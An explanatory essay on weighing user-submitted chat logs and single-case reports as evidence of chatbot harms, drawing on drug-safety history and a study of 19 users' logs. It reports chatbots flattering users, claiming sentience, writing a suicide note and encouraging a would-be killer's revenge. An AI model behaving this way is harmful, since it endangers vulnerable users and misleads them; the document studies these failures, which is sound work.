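# Using user-submitted chat logs and single-case reports as evidence for AI harms

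## What single-case reports and chat logs are, and the four questions they are asked to answer

A chatbot is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers messages in ordinary language. Much of what the public knows about people whom chatbots may have harmed comes from single-case reports, which are accounts of one person's harm written by that person, a relative, a clinician, a journalist or a lawyer. Some of these reports rely on a chat log, the recorded messages between the user and the chatbot. The reports are appearing while lawmakers are writing rules for chatbots. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services, in its *Supplementary Report* (2026), counted around 100 chatbot bills in US state legislatures this year, 16 of them signed into law, and noted that journalism and academic research had begun to reveal the harms.

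### The Rottenberg case

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. Months later, her best friend visited the family, asked to see Rottenberg's laptop, and found her conversations with ChatGPT. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, gave the nearly 1,800-page log to NPR, which reported on the case in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

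Most of the log is about everyday things such as recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But Rottenberg had also pasted in a prompt, popular on Reddit, that told ChatGPT to act as a therapist called Harry. She asked Harry about psychiatric drugs, doses and interactions, and got answers. Her human therapist did not know she was suicidal, but she told ChatGPT, which replied with a six-step plan that included seeing a therapist and calling 988, the US crisis line. ChatGPT twice refused to write a suicide note for her, but the third time it wrote the note she left for her parents.

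What may a reader conclude from this? People who disagree about such a case are often answering different questions, and it helps to give each one a name:

1. Authenticity: did this exchange happen?
2. Conduct: did the chatbot behave badly in it?
3. Causation: did that behaviour cause the harm?
4. Frequency: how often does this occur?

The Rottenberg log is probably authentic. It came from her own laptop, her parents chose not to sue, and OpenAI's spokesperson, in the reply NPR quotes, offered condolences and did not dispute the messages. A little doubt remains because nobody reports having compared the log with OpenAI's own records.

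The evidence on ChatGPT's conduct is more mixed. Few people would defend writing the note, but opinions of the rest depend on the standard applied. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought that ChatGPT answered Rottenberg's requests without addressing her state of mind, and that it should have explored why she was hiding her thoughts from her therapist. Reiley faults it for never assessing her risk of suicide. Those are standards for a therapist, and a general-purpose program that names a crisis line and recommends professional help has met a lower one. Chatterjee (2026), in *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*, the broadcast version of the story, called ChatGPT's advice on anxiety reasonable. Readers can't tell from the log which standard to apply, but they can argue over the actual words.

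A chat log can't settle whether the chatbot caused harm. Chatterjee reported that Reiley does not believe ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, but does think that without it more of Sophie's distress would have spilled over to real people, "and she might be alive today." If the chatbot did harm by standing in for a friend or a therapist, it could have done so with impeccable replies, so judging its conduct as good or bad doesn't settle causation. The log also can't show what Rottenberg would have told her therapist if she hadn't had Harry.

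How often harm occurs is even harder to establish from a single case, because 1,800 pages about one person are still evidence about only one person. OpenAI has reported that in a given week 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 900 million users, NPR calculated, that is over 1.35 million people a week. This figure shows how many people disclose such thoughts to ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed. Many of them would have had the thoughts anyway, and the chatbot may have helped some of them.

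Case summaries often combine these questions. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs an AI incident monitor that publishes machine-written summaries of news stories. OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Induces Delusions and Dangerous Behavior in User* (2026) concerns Adam Hourican, a man in Northern Ireland who armed himself against imaginary threats after long conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The word "induces" refers both to what Grok did and to the effect this had on Hourican. A reader could accept every message in Hourican's log and still want separate evidence that Grok caused his delusions and behaviour.

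### Kinds of record, from the most direct to the least

The most direct record of a conversation is on the provider's servers, and outsiders rarely see it. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at the company that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. Reiter complains in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that vendors treat usage data as commercially sensitive and don't share it.

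The next kind of log is the account export, a data file that the user downloads from the provider, with whatever timestamps and model names the provider includes. An export can cover months of use, so a reader can see what came before and after the alarming part. A log's provenance is its documented path from the provider's servers to the person who analyses it. For an export, that path includes at least one stage that others can't observe, while the user has the file.

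A shared link is a web page on which the provider displays a conversation that the user has chosen to share, though some users don't realise that this publishes it. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok has users in shock* reported that Grok's "share" button had left hundreds of thousands of chats open to search engines. These pages are unusual as evidence of harm because the text comes straight from the provider, but nobody submitted it as a complaint and a reader can't tell what happened to the person afterwards.

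Screenshots show a few messages, chosen by the person who took them. Accounts from memory rank below screenshots. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Toronto who came to believe that he and ChatGPT had made a mathematical discovery, recalled in NPR's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) that the chatbot called his outsider's perspective an advantage. He introduced this with the phrase "would say things like". His account gives the gist of the exchange, but it can't show how hard the chatbot pushed or what he had typed just before.

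The least direct material is the imitated conversation, in which someone later puts similar questions to a chatbot and records the answers. This tests the chatbot as it is on that later date, with a different person typing. Imitations, retellings from memory and texts pieced together from fragments are all reconstructed logs, and readers should distinguish them from recorded logs even when they are formatted as dialogue.

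Regardless of how useful its log is, a report can be first-hand, from the affected person, or second-hand, from someone else. The Rottenberg case is a mix of the two, because the messages are her own but everything about how she was living at the time comes from her mother.

### How the reports arrive

Reiter points out that the UK and many other countries require harmful incidents involving medicines and medical devices to be reported to the government. There is no comparable rule for chatbots, so most people don't know of any way to report harm, and the rest use whichever one they know.

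One way researchers collect chat logs is by asking users to submit them. SPIRALS, a project of Stanford and three other American universities, asks visitors to its home page whether they have had a harmful experience with a chatbot, and invites them to submit an account and, optionally, transcripts. The group's 2026 study of 19 users' logs is the best-known work of this kind. Because the invitation asks about harm, people whose long conversations helped them or had no effect have no reason to respond.

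The Human Line Project has become the main channel for these reports. Futurism describes it as a Canadian grassroots advocacy organisation, founded by Etienne Brisson of Quebec. Brisson, a business coach, had a relative who was hospitalised involuntarily for three weeks after becoming convinced that ChatGPT was sentient. Finding little help, Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories, wrote to about 25 people and invited them to fill in a Google form. Around ten replied, and Brisson told NPR that among them "there were six deaths or hospitalizations." The proportion is high, but Brisson had chosen people who were already posting about a crisis.

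The project's support group had about 200 members according to NPR and about 400 according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, which adds that the group now vets newcomers because trolls had got in. The project's collection of cases is separate from the group's membership, which includes friends and relatives. By May 2026 the collection had 414 cases from 31 countries, according to a BBC report relayed by The Asia Business Daily's *"Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife"... Cases of 'AI-Induced Delusions' Spreading*. Moderators also put willing members in touch with researchers and journalists, so the group is also a source for several of the other routes.

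Journalists often get the chat logs. Micky Small, a writer in Los Angeles, shared transcripts in which ChatGPT names the date, the beach and even the bench where a soulmate will be waiting with NPR for *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026). Four months later her story appeared again in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. News stories also bring new members to the support group. A man called James was still trying to free a "sentient" ChatGPT from OpenAI when he read about Brooks in The New York Times, recognised himself, and joined.

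Lawyers write complaints to win their cases. Incident databases, which are public or official records of harm involving AI, include some of these cases. One entry on AI Incident Database's *Chatbot developers* page covers the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon whose parents say that ChatGPT reinforced his suicidal thinking; the editors put "allegedly" in the title. Campaigners also collect reports. In Australia, Digital Rights Watch's *AI Harms Register* (2026) has a public form for them.

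Clinicians write the fewest reports, but theirs contain the most medical detail, including facts about history, drug use and sleep that newspapers seldom give. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who became severely manic over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use. According to the report, he had no personal or family history of mental illness, no drug use and no sign of physical disorder on examination. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old medical professional who was taking a prescribed stimulant and had just come through a 36-hour sleep deficit.

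These routes overlap, so one person can appear in several places. Brooks helped found the support group, told his story to The New York Times, became the Human Line Project's first employee and, in November 2025, sued OpenAI. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a review by Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), cites an unnamed man who believed he had a world-changing formula and had no psychiatric history. He is very probably Brooks. Hourican's story passed from the BBC through a Korean news agency to The Asia Business Daily, where his surname appeared without its first letter, so anyone counting cases by name would count him twice.

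### What a reader needs to know about the chatbot

A chatbot runs on a language model, which produces text by predicting likely continuations of the text it receives, called the context. The context normally includes as much of the conversation so far as fits, along with the system prompt, which contains instructions from the company that the user never sees. Many chatbots also have a memory feature that carries over details from earlier chats. A log of one conversation may therefore lack some of the text that shaped the replies.

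Small omissions can change what a chat log appears to show. ChatGPT wrote to Rottenberg, "I am Harry, your personal therapist." In a screenshot without the Reddit prompt, it would look as though ChatGPT had taken on the role unasked. With the prompt included, the complaint is instead that ChatGPT accepted the role, which OpenAI could have built it to decline. Hidden instructions are harder to recover. When Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025, an academic interviewed for NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) thought that changes to its instructions had encouraged the toxic output. xAI removed a line from the system prompt, but a user's log would ordinarily include only the output, not that line.

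Companies also change the model without changing the product's name. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic, according to *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user. That update can't explain two of the cases above, because Rottenberg had died in February and Brooks's trouble began in May. Mental health experts told Chatterjee that general chatbots have become much safer since Rottenberg's death. If so, putting her questions to today's ChatGPT would reveal little about the version she used.

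Sycophancy persisted after the update because it comes from ordinary training. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, trace it to a method that adjusts models according to human ratings and so rewards agreeable answers. Over a long exchange, this can contribute to a delusional spiral, in which a user's false beliefs grow while the chatbot affirms or elaborates them. Brooks began with a question about pi and ended up phoning government authorities about a threat to encryption that didn't exist. He stopped being certain only after he took the claims to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini.

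Newspapers often call such episodes "AI psychosis". The term is not a diagnosis; experts told The Washington Post (2025) that it had caught on online. John Torous, a psychiatrist interviewed for Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), separates four things it can mean. The chatbot may trigger symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, worsen an existing illness, help to build a story that moves the person towards risky acts, or merely be the subject of the delusion. In the last case, someone developing schizophrenia may decide that a chatbot has supernatural powers, but would probably develop the illness without it. Parts of that person's log could look much like Brooks's. Tong and colleagues prefer "AI-induced psychosis", but explain that they don't mean "induced" causally, although the word implies a cause.

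The same four questions apply to harms other than delusions, such as those from bad medical advice. The chatbot's conduct can be easier to judge in these cases, since a pharmacist can check a recommended dose against a reference book. Judging causation still requires knowing whether the person took the dose and what else they were taking. Reiter found that most trials of chatbots' health advice use people pretending to be patients, who may behave quite differently from sick people, so reports from real users also fill a gap here.

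### Three views of what the material is worth

One view is that a few well-documented cases are enough to count as a signal, meaning information that suggests a possible new harm and deserves investigation before anyone has shown that the product causes it. Another is that a chat log is more than testimony because it directly shows what the product did. A third is that such reports can't measure risk, however many there are, because nobody knows how many people used the same chatbot in the same way and came to no harm.

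## The view that a few good cases are enough to raise an alarm

People who treat a few chatbot cases as a warning are following a practice from medicine. Doctors often learn that a drug is dangerous because one of them notices something odd in a patient and tells the others. This is part of pharmacovigilance, the detection and assessment of harms from medicines, mainly once they are in use. Its best-known case is thalidomide.

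### Thalidomide

On 16 December 1961 The Lancet printed a five-sentence letter from William McBride, an obstetrician in New South Wales. McBride wrote that about 1.5% of babies have congenital abnormalities, but that almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy, as a sedative or for nausea, had multiple severe ones. He mentioned extra fingers, fused fingers and long bones that were abnormally short. He asked whether any readers had seen the same thing.

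Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician in Hamburg, replied to McBride's letter in *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* (1962), saying that he had seen 52 malformed infants whose mothers had taken the drug under its German name, Contergan. His suspicion had started with a single patient, a mother who had developed tingling and weakness in her hands and feet while taking the drug, according to *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect*, a commentary by the epidemiologist Jan Vandenbroucke in the James Lind Library. Lenz then worked out which part of pregnancy carried the most risk, and compared how often the defect occurred in users' babies and in the general population. He found that 41 of 46 mothers of babies with the limb defect had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy, according to Sydney University Press. He presented this work in Düsseldorf a month before McBride's letter appeared.

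The British distributor had stopped selling the drug two weeks before McBride's letter came out, because of reports from overseas, so the usual story that one doctor's letter stopped a disaster isn't quite right. The letter is also a little more than an anecdote, since it compares two percentages, although McBride didn't give the number of babies behind the 20%. But the distributor was right to stop sales "pending further investigation", while the link was still only a possibility. By then West Germany had thousands of affected children.

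Vandenbroucke says doctors noticed the defect because it was almost unheard of and very striking to look at. He also describes a young woman with a rare tumour of the vagina, whose mother suggested that the cause might be diethylstilboestrol, a drug the mother had taken during the pregnancy two decades earlier. The mother was right, though her report, like many of the chatbot reports, was second-hand and came from someone with no medical standing.

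After thalidomide, governments set up spontaneous reporting systems, in which a central body receives unsolicited reports of suspected harm. Britain's Yellow Card scheme began in 1964.

### Why one case can carry weight

Vandenbroucke (2001), in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, argued that doctors were wrong to rank case reports as second-class evidence, because reports and trials serve different purposes. Trials are the best way to decide whether a treatment works, but a poor way to discover something nobody was looking for. Case reports have high sensitivity for novelty, meaning that they catch many of the new things there are to catch, and lower specificity, meaning that they also catch things that turn out to be nothing. Vandenbroucke credited them with prompting most, if not all, of a then-recent series of drug withdrawals.

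Vandenbroucke pointed out that even without a formal comparison group, a doctor writing a case report has a comparison in mind, either the normal course of the disease or how seldom two things occur together. A few cases are therefore stronger evidence when the events are rare. In 1963 a journal reported five patients who had developed Fanconi syndrome, a rare kidney disorder, after taking degraded tetracycline. Hardly anyone gets the syndrome or takes degraded tetracycline, so five people with both were unlikely to be a coincidence. Another report that year described three women who had lost hair while on the contraceptive pill. Hair loss and pill use are both common among women, so those three cases are very weak evidence that the pill was the cause.

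A single alarming case is also more useful when the product is new. There may be no other evidence to go on, whereas a case involving a product that has been in use for decades has to be weighed against everything people already know about it. Most of the people who will eventually use a new product also haven't started yet, so a warning can still reach them.

People can easily confuse how severe a reported harm is with how likely the report is to be correct. A report of a death is no more likely to be correct than a report of a rash, but ignoring it does more harm if it is correct.

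Vandenbroucke also took a "rule of four" from research on workplace poisons. Under this rule, people discover a hazard spontaneously only if a single doctor or agency sees at least four or so cases within a short time and the exposure multiplies the risk at least fourfold. A product that raises the risk of a common illness by half could harm many people without any doctor noticing a pattern, so a lack of alarming cases isn't proof of safety.

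Some cases can do more than raise an alarm. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, described four situations in which one well-documented report can establish that a drug caused the harm:

- The damage consists of the drug itself, as when a kidney stone is made mostly of triamterene, a diuretic.
- The injury's place or pattern points to the drug, as with mouth ulcers from aspirin applied inside the mouth.
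- A physical test demonstrates the reaction. For a suspected allergy to a drug in sunlight, a doctor can put the drug on the skin under ultraviolet light, with patches that lack the drug or the light for comparison.
- The patient has an infection, and the microbe matches the one in a contaminated batch.

They considered a kidney stone made of triamterene to be strong evidence that the drug caused it, but warned that the drug is sometimes not the cause. A stone that contains only a little of the drug may have been forming anyway. Even when a case is definitive, measuring the size of the risk still takes a study.

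No chatbot case offers evidence as strong as a drug found in a kidney stone. The nearest equivalent is a belief with details that only the chatbot could have supplied. Micky Small went to wait for a soulmate because ChatGPT had told her when and where to go, and if her transcripts are genuine, there is little doubt that the idea came from ChatGPT. But that establishes only the source of one belief. If someone was already becoming psychotic, the chatbot could have added details to the illness without causing it, just as triamterene can leave a trace in a stone that had already formed.

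### How earlier alarms turned out

In *Validity of anecdotal reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, Venning (1982) checked whether warnings of drug reactions published in 1963 were later confirmed. Venning, a medical officer at the British health department, went through that year's issues of four leading medical journals and found 52 reports that each seemed to be the first warning of a reaction. Five were deliberate studies and the other 47 were anecdotes. Where an anecdote left reasonable doubt, Venning searched textbooks, databases and the department's files for confirmation from the next 18 years.

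| Venning's verdict on the 47 anecdotes | Number |
|---|---|
| Cause plain from the type of reaction, such as collapse straight after a dose | 14 |
| Convincing on other grounds, such as the reaction returning when the patient took the drug again | 14 |
| Doubtful in 1963, verified later | 7 |
| Doubtful in 1963, still unverified | 12 |

The first three rows add up to 35 out of 47, or 74%. Vandenbroucke called this record "amazingly good" and wrote that the 35 had held up after further investigation. That is too generous, because Venning looked further into only the 19 doubtful reports. The other 28 count as correct because Venning found them convincing on reading them. The 19 are the real test of prediction, and seven of them (37%) came true.

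That figure is uncertain, because most of the 12 unverified suspicions concerned rare blood disorders, and a true reaction that strikes one patient in a million might not turn up again in 18 years. Still, Venning thought that up to two-thirds of the doubtful anecdotes could be false alarms and that regulators should not act on them as they stood. Venning proposed sorting reports before acting, giving priority to those that described a reaction returning on a second exposure, fitted the drug's known pharmacology, or repeated a very rare event.

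This sorting would have given low priority to one of the most important warnings, a 1963 report that linked the contraceptive pill to a heart attack. Heart attacks are common, so the case wasn't convincing. It took seven years for a study to verify the link and 13 for doctors in general to accept it. During that time, women were deciding whether to take the pill without a firm answer about this risk.

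Loke, Price and colleagues (2006), in *Case reports of suspected adverse drug reactions*, examined whether anyone follows up such suspicions. They took 63 suspected reactions that five medical journals had published in 1997 and looked in 2003 for later research on each. They found no detailed evaluation of 52 of them (83%). Controlled studies supported the suspicion in three cases.

Nobody had tested most of the other 60 suspected reactions, so the survey shows how seldom reports were followed up. It doesn't show that only three of the 63 alarms were true. The Medicines Compendium, a reference book that doctors use, had still added 15 of the suspected reactions, only one of which had been confirmed. Loke and colleagues concluded that published case reports are of limited value as warnings. One of those colleagues was Jeffrey Aronson, and in the same year he and Hauben argued that some anecdotes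 are definitive. The two positions are compatible, because a few reports can be conclusive on their own while the others need further investigation.

Things don't seem to have improved. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* (Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja, 2024) looked at 56 suspected reactions that researchers had found by statistical analysis of reporting databases. It found no study that confirmed any of them, and one that counted against a suspected link between antivirals and miscarriage.

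An alarm can last a long time if nobody checks it. In 1888 Paul Ehrlich described the first published case of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow. The patient was pregnant, and pregnancy stayed on the list of possible causes for more than a century. Vandenbroucke and colleagues eventually collected more cases and questioned the link. They found fewer cases than expected given the enormous number of pregnancies since 1888, and several of the women neither recovered when the pregnancy ended nor relapsed in the next one.

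### Østergaard's hypothesis and the cases that followed

The suspicion about chatbots came before the cases. In August 2023 Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the Danish psychiatrist who later described the man with first-episode mania, published an editorial suggesting that chatbots could trigger or worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had no patients to point to. Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* quotes him calling it a gut feeling from trying the chatbots himself. According to PsyPost's *ChatGPT psychosis*, he reasoned that a chatbot seems alive even though the user knows it is a machine, and that this conflict could set off psychosis in a predisposed person, especially if the chatbot also agrees with far-fetched ideas. In his invented examples, one user believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot, and another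 has devised a planet-saving climate plan with ChatGPT.

He wrote the hypothesis down before the cases appeared, so he couldn't have fitted it to them, and that counts in its favour. Some of the cases closely match the examples he invented. Tong and colleagues mention users who believed they had to rescue the planet from climate change with a chatbot's help, and others whom a chatbot had told that the FBI was targeting them. But they also note that people with psychosis have been working new technology into their delusions for over a century, so it was fairly safe to predict that chatbots would turn up in delusions. His riskier prediction was that chatbots would make people ill, or more ill, and matching themes can't confirm that.

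Since 2023, chatbot users and, more often, their relatives have been writing to Østergaard with accounts that support his concern. Care is also needed here because people with no harm to report have no reason to write to him, just as they had no reason to answer the SPIRALS invitation.

In *Chatbots and delusions*, Østergaard (2025) wrote that the original concern had been speculation and that several reports had since substantiated it. He proposed that chatbots might also drive mania by boosting an elated mood, keeping up with racing thoughts, encouraging hypersexuality and reducing the user's sleep. To test this, he opened a new ChatGPT account and pretended to be at least mildly manic. ChatGPT praised him, drafted a flirtatious text message to a waitress and helped him with a pitch for an astrological cryptocurrency. He acknowledged that this was a single conversation held to prove a point,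 and that he may have steered the chatbot. The test shows that ChatGPT could behave this way at the time, but not how this would affect someone who is really manic.

Better evidence began to arrive in 2026, but there isn't much of it. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a search of Danish psychiatric notes, co-authored by Østergaard, that found 38 patients whose chatbot use may have harmed them. Kahlon, Wallace and colleagues (2026), in *The Parallel Consultation*, cite a review that catalogued 26 apparent cases of psychosis during heavy chatbot use. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* covers an experiment that tested the chatbot's replies to psychotic prompts. But *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found only seven articles on AI psychosis, of which six were conceptual and one tested chatbots with simulated users.

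Researchers in the field mostly describe their findings as preliminary. Tong and colleagues call their review hypothesis-generating, and defend their use of press stories and court documents by arguing that signals often appear in public before they reach clinical registries. Olisaeloka and colleagues call the evidence "nascent", and Kahlon and colleagues say the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Østergaard is personally "quite certain" of a causal link, but he told Aarhus University that his opinion is uninteresting until someone tests it. He wants case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients, and experiments on volunteers.

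The chatbot cases meet only some of the standards that drug safety uses to judge a signal. The product is new and the harms are severe, but the harms aren't rare. ChatGPT has so many users that a great many will become psychotic or suicidal for unrelated reasons, so the cases are more like heart attacks in women on the pill than birth defects from thalidomide. Sycophancy gives them a plausible mechanism, which is roughly what Venning meant by a pharmacological basis. Venning also thought it telling if reactions occurred mainly at high doses, and many of the chatbot cases involve extremely heavy use. But a person who is becoming ill may use a chatbot more because of the illness, as Olisaeloka and colleagues point out, and high doses of a prescribed drug don't usually have that problem.

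The suspicion about the pill looked weak at first but was correct, and confirming it took 13 years. If confirming harm from chatbots took as long, counting from Østergaard's 2023 editorial, the answer would come in 2036. OpenAI has already replaced the models that the first patients used, so a study that slow would be about a product that no longer exists.

### False alarms and the price of a precaution

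Whether to act on a few cases depends on how likely the alarm is to be false, how burdensome the precaution would be, and how much harm it would prevent. The main objection to acting, that the alarm may well be false, concerns only the first of these. Venning's 12 unverified suspicions show that a false alarm is a serious possibility.

Let *p* be the probability that the chatbot causes the harm, *B* how much harm the precaution would prevent if the chatbot does cause it, and *C* the burden the precaution imposes. On average, the precaution is worth taking when *p* × *B* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C*/*B*.

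Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has 10 million users and a few reports suggest that all-night conversations are triggering mania in some of them. If the suspicion is right, these conversations cause 100 hospital admissions a year, and avoiding each one is worth $100,000. The company could show a late-night message suggesting sleep, a version of the "sleep nudges" that Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend. This would prevent 10 admissions and cost $50,000 a year, including the annoyance to users. Switching the chatbot off overnight for everyone would prevent 80 admissions and cost $6 million, or 60 cents a user.

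| | Sleep message | Overnight shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year (*C*) | $50,000 | $6 million |
| Benefit per year if the suspicion is right (*B*) | $1 million | $8 million |
| Probability needed to break even (*C*/*B*) | 5% | 75% |
| Average benefit if *p* is 10% | $100,000 | $800,000 |

At a probability of 10%, the alarm is false nine times out of ten, but the message is still worth twice what it costs. The shutdown would lose $5.2 million a year on average. To justify replacing the message with a shutdown, the company would need to be about 85% sure, rather than 75%, because the message would already be preventing 10 of the admissions.

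This choice doesn't require an exact value for *p*, which nobody can give after a few case reports. Someone who thinks *p* is 8% and someone who thinks it is 70% should both choose the message.

The message is also reversible, since the company can delete it the same day if a good study finds that late-night use is harmless. Irreversible precautions need a higher probability of harm, partly because they can make it impossible to find out whether the harm was real. One of Venning's 1963 reports described liver damage in two patients on phenoxypropazine, an antidepressant related to five drugs that had already caused such damage. That was a good reason to take the drug off the market, but nobody could verify the reaction afterward.

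Østergaard recommends one precaution of each kind while the evidence is still weak. He wants psychiatric services to advise people with a psychotic or bipolar disorder, or a family history of severe mental illness, to be very careful with chatbots. This advice takes a few minutes of a clinician's time, so even a small *p* justifies it. He also wants laws that require chatbots to pass "psychological safety tests" before release. Those tests could be expensive and could delay useful products, so they need either stronger evidence or a large *B*. With hundreds of millions of users, *B* might well be large, but case reports don't contain the numbers needed to estimate it.

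Precautions can also do harm that is easy to miss. Kahlon and colleagues describe interviews with 19 people who used chatbots for mental health support. Some had run into safeguards that cut the conversation short or sent them to professional help, and felt rejected at their lowest point. One began to self-censor afterward. A crisis message costs a company almost nothing to display, but if it makes some suicidal users stop saying that they are suicidal, that harm should be counted in *C* too.

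## The view that chat logs directly show what the chatbot did

A chatbot affects people almost entirely through words, and the app usually saves those words. A reader can therefore judge the chatbot's conduct without settling whether it caused any harm. If a chatbot encourages a user to attack someone, it has failed even if the user does nothing. When a patient falls ill after taking a drug, doctors have no such record and must infer what the drug did inside the body from the symptoms, the timing and what they know about the drug.

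The SPIRALS study of 19 users' logs relies on the argument that chat logs directly show what the chatbot did (Moore, Mehta et al., 2026, *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*).

Lawyers and officials also care about what chatbots wrote. Moore and colleagues recount that in November 2025 two legal organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. In such a case, a log can establish what the chatbot replied. Someone suing a drug company has no comparable record. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards that would "mitigate the harm caused by sycophantic and delusional outputs". A log can show that an output was sycophantic or delusional, but not that it caused harm.

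### How Moore and colleagues labelled 391,562 messages

The researchers collected some of the logs through a public online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. They received others through the Human Line Project, which had removed identifying details. Journalists referred some of the participants after investigating their stories, and the journalists' reporting matched the logs. The logs also matched the accounts that many of the same people gave in interviews for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026).

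The 19 participants supplied 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. One participant supplied 121,415 of the messages, or 31%, and another supplied 125. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067. When the files recorded which model replied, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI used in ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025.

Even a genuine log needs processing before anyone can count what is in it. ChatGPT's export files store a conversation as a branching tree, because users can edit an old message or ask for a different reply. The researchers kept one branch of each tree, so if a user had rejected three sober replies before getting a flattering one, the analysis would normally include only the flattering one.

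Next, to decide what to look for, five of the researchers read samples from all the logs, and the team drew up 53 candidate codes, which it later cut to 28. Each code labels one thing a message can do, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, or a chatbot claiming to be sentient or telling users that their ideas have historic importance.

The researchers used a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to check every message against every code because doing so by hand would have taken far too long. For each code, Gemini received a message, the three messages before it and a description of the code, and scored the code's fit from 0 to 10. The threshold for a match was 7 for most codes, and 9 for codes about violence and self-harm and a few others.

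By this method, users endorsed a delusion in 15.5% of their messages, and chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Moore and colleagues report in the summary of the published version that more than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

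The replies to people in crisis have received the most attention. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After users expressed violent thoughts, it discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged it in 33.3%.

One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her and, if he still wanted revenge after that, take it with her beside him. No plausible standard of conduct permits that reply. The argument from logs is strongest in cases like this, because anyone can read the message and judge it without relying on a theory of psychosis or an estimate of risk.

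### How far to trust the labels

Readers have to take more on trust with the percentages than with the individual replies, because the percentages depend on Gemini having labelled the messages correctly. To check the labels, the researchers took 20 messages for each code, ten that Gemini had flagged and ten chosen at random, 560 in all. Three of the researchers judged each message without seeing Gemini's answer.

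Moore and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The humans agreed with one another at 0.613, and Gemini agreed with the human majority nearly as well, at 0.566. Moore and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate to substantial.

But most of Gemini's errors were false positives. It flagged 116 messages that the human majority thought did not fit a code, and missed 8 that the majority thought did. In the random half of the sample, Gemini found 49 matches and the humans found 25. If that ratio holds across the logs, human readers would have counted about half as many matches as Gemini did.

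The excess isn't spread evenly across the codes:

| What the chatbot did, according to Gemini | Flagged test messages that most reviewers confirmed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Expressed romantic interest | 11 of 12 | 0.898 |
| Claimed or implied sentience | 13 of 14 | 0.886 |
| Restated what the user had said | 3 of 9 | 0.355 |
| Facilitated violence | 3 of 10 | 0.300 |
| Misrepresented its abilities | 5 of 14 | 0.250 |
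| Gave the user or the chat grand significance | 4 of 13 | 0.237 |

Each of these results is rough because there were so few messages per code. Still, the finding that chatbots claimed sentience in about a fifth of their messages looks fairly solid. The finding that they ascribed grand significance in 37.5% of their messages looks doubtful, because reviewers rejected most of the examples they saw. The reviewers also disagreed with each other about that code, with a kappa of 0.167, so the definition may be part of the problem. Agreement was also poor for misrepresented abilities, where the preprint's text gives a kappa of 0.08 and its table gives 0.25.

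The researchers checked the most sensitive labels more carefully. Two of them read every message that Gemini had flagged as a user's suicidal or violent thought and kept only those they could confirm. They kept 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones, rejecting nearly four in ten of the messages flagged as violent. In the smaller test, 8 of 10 messages flagged as violent had been confirmed, but ten messages are too few to estimate a label's accuracy reliably.

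This check made the count of violent users more accurate, but not the count of bad replies. The 33.3% figure means that after about a third of the 82 confirmed messages, one of the next three messages was a reply that Gemini had labelled as facilitating violence. Nobody checked all those replies by hand, and reviewers confirmed that label in only 3 of 10 test cases. One doubtful example involved a launch button in what may have been a science-fiction fantasy. Gemini may have been more accurate just after a real threat, where encouragement is easier to recognise. But if it was still right only three times in ten, the true figure would be about 10%. The 16.7% figure for discouraging violence has the same problem. The researchers rejected one example in which the chatbot begged the user to put down a knife, because they thought it was trying to prevent self-harm.

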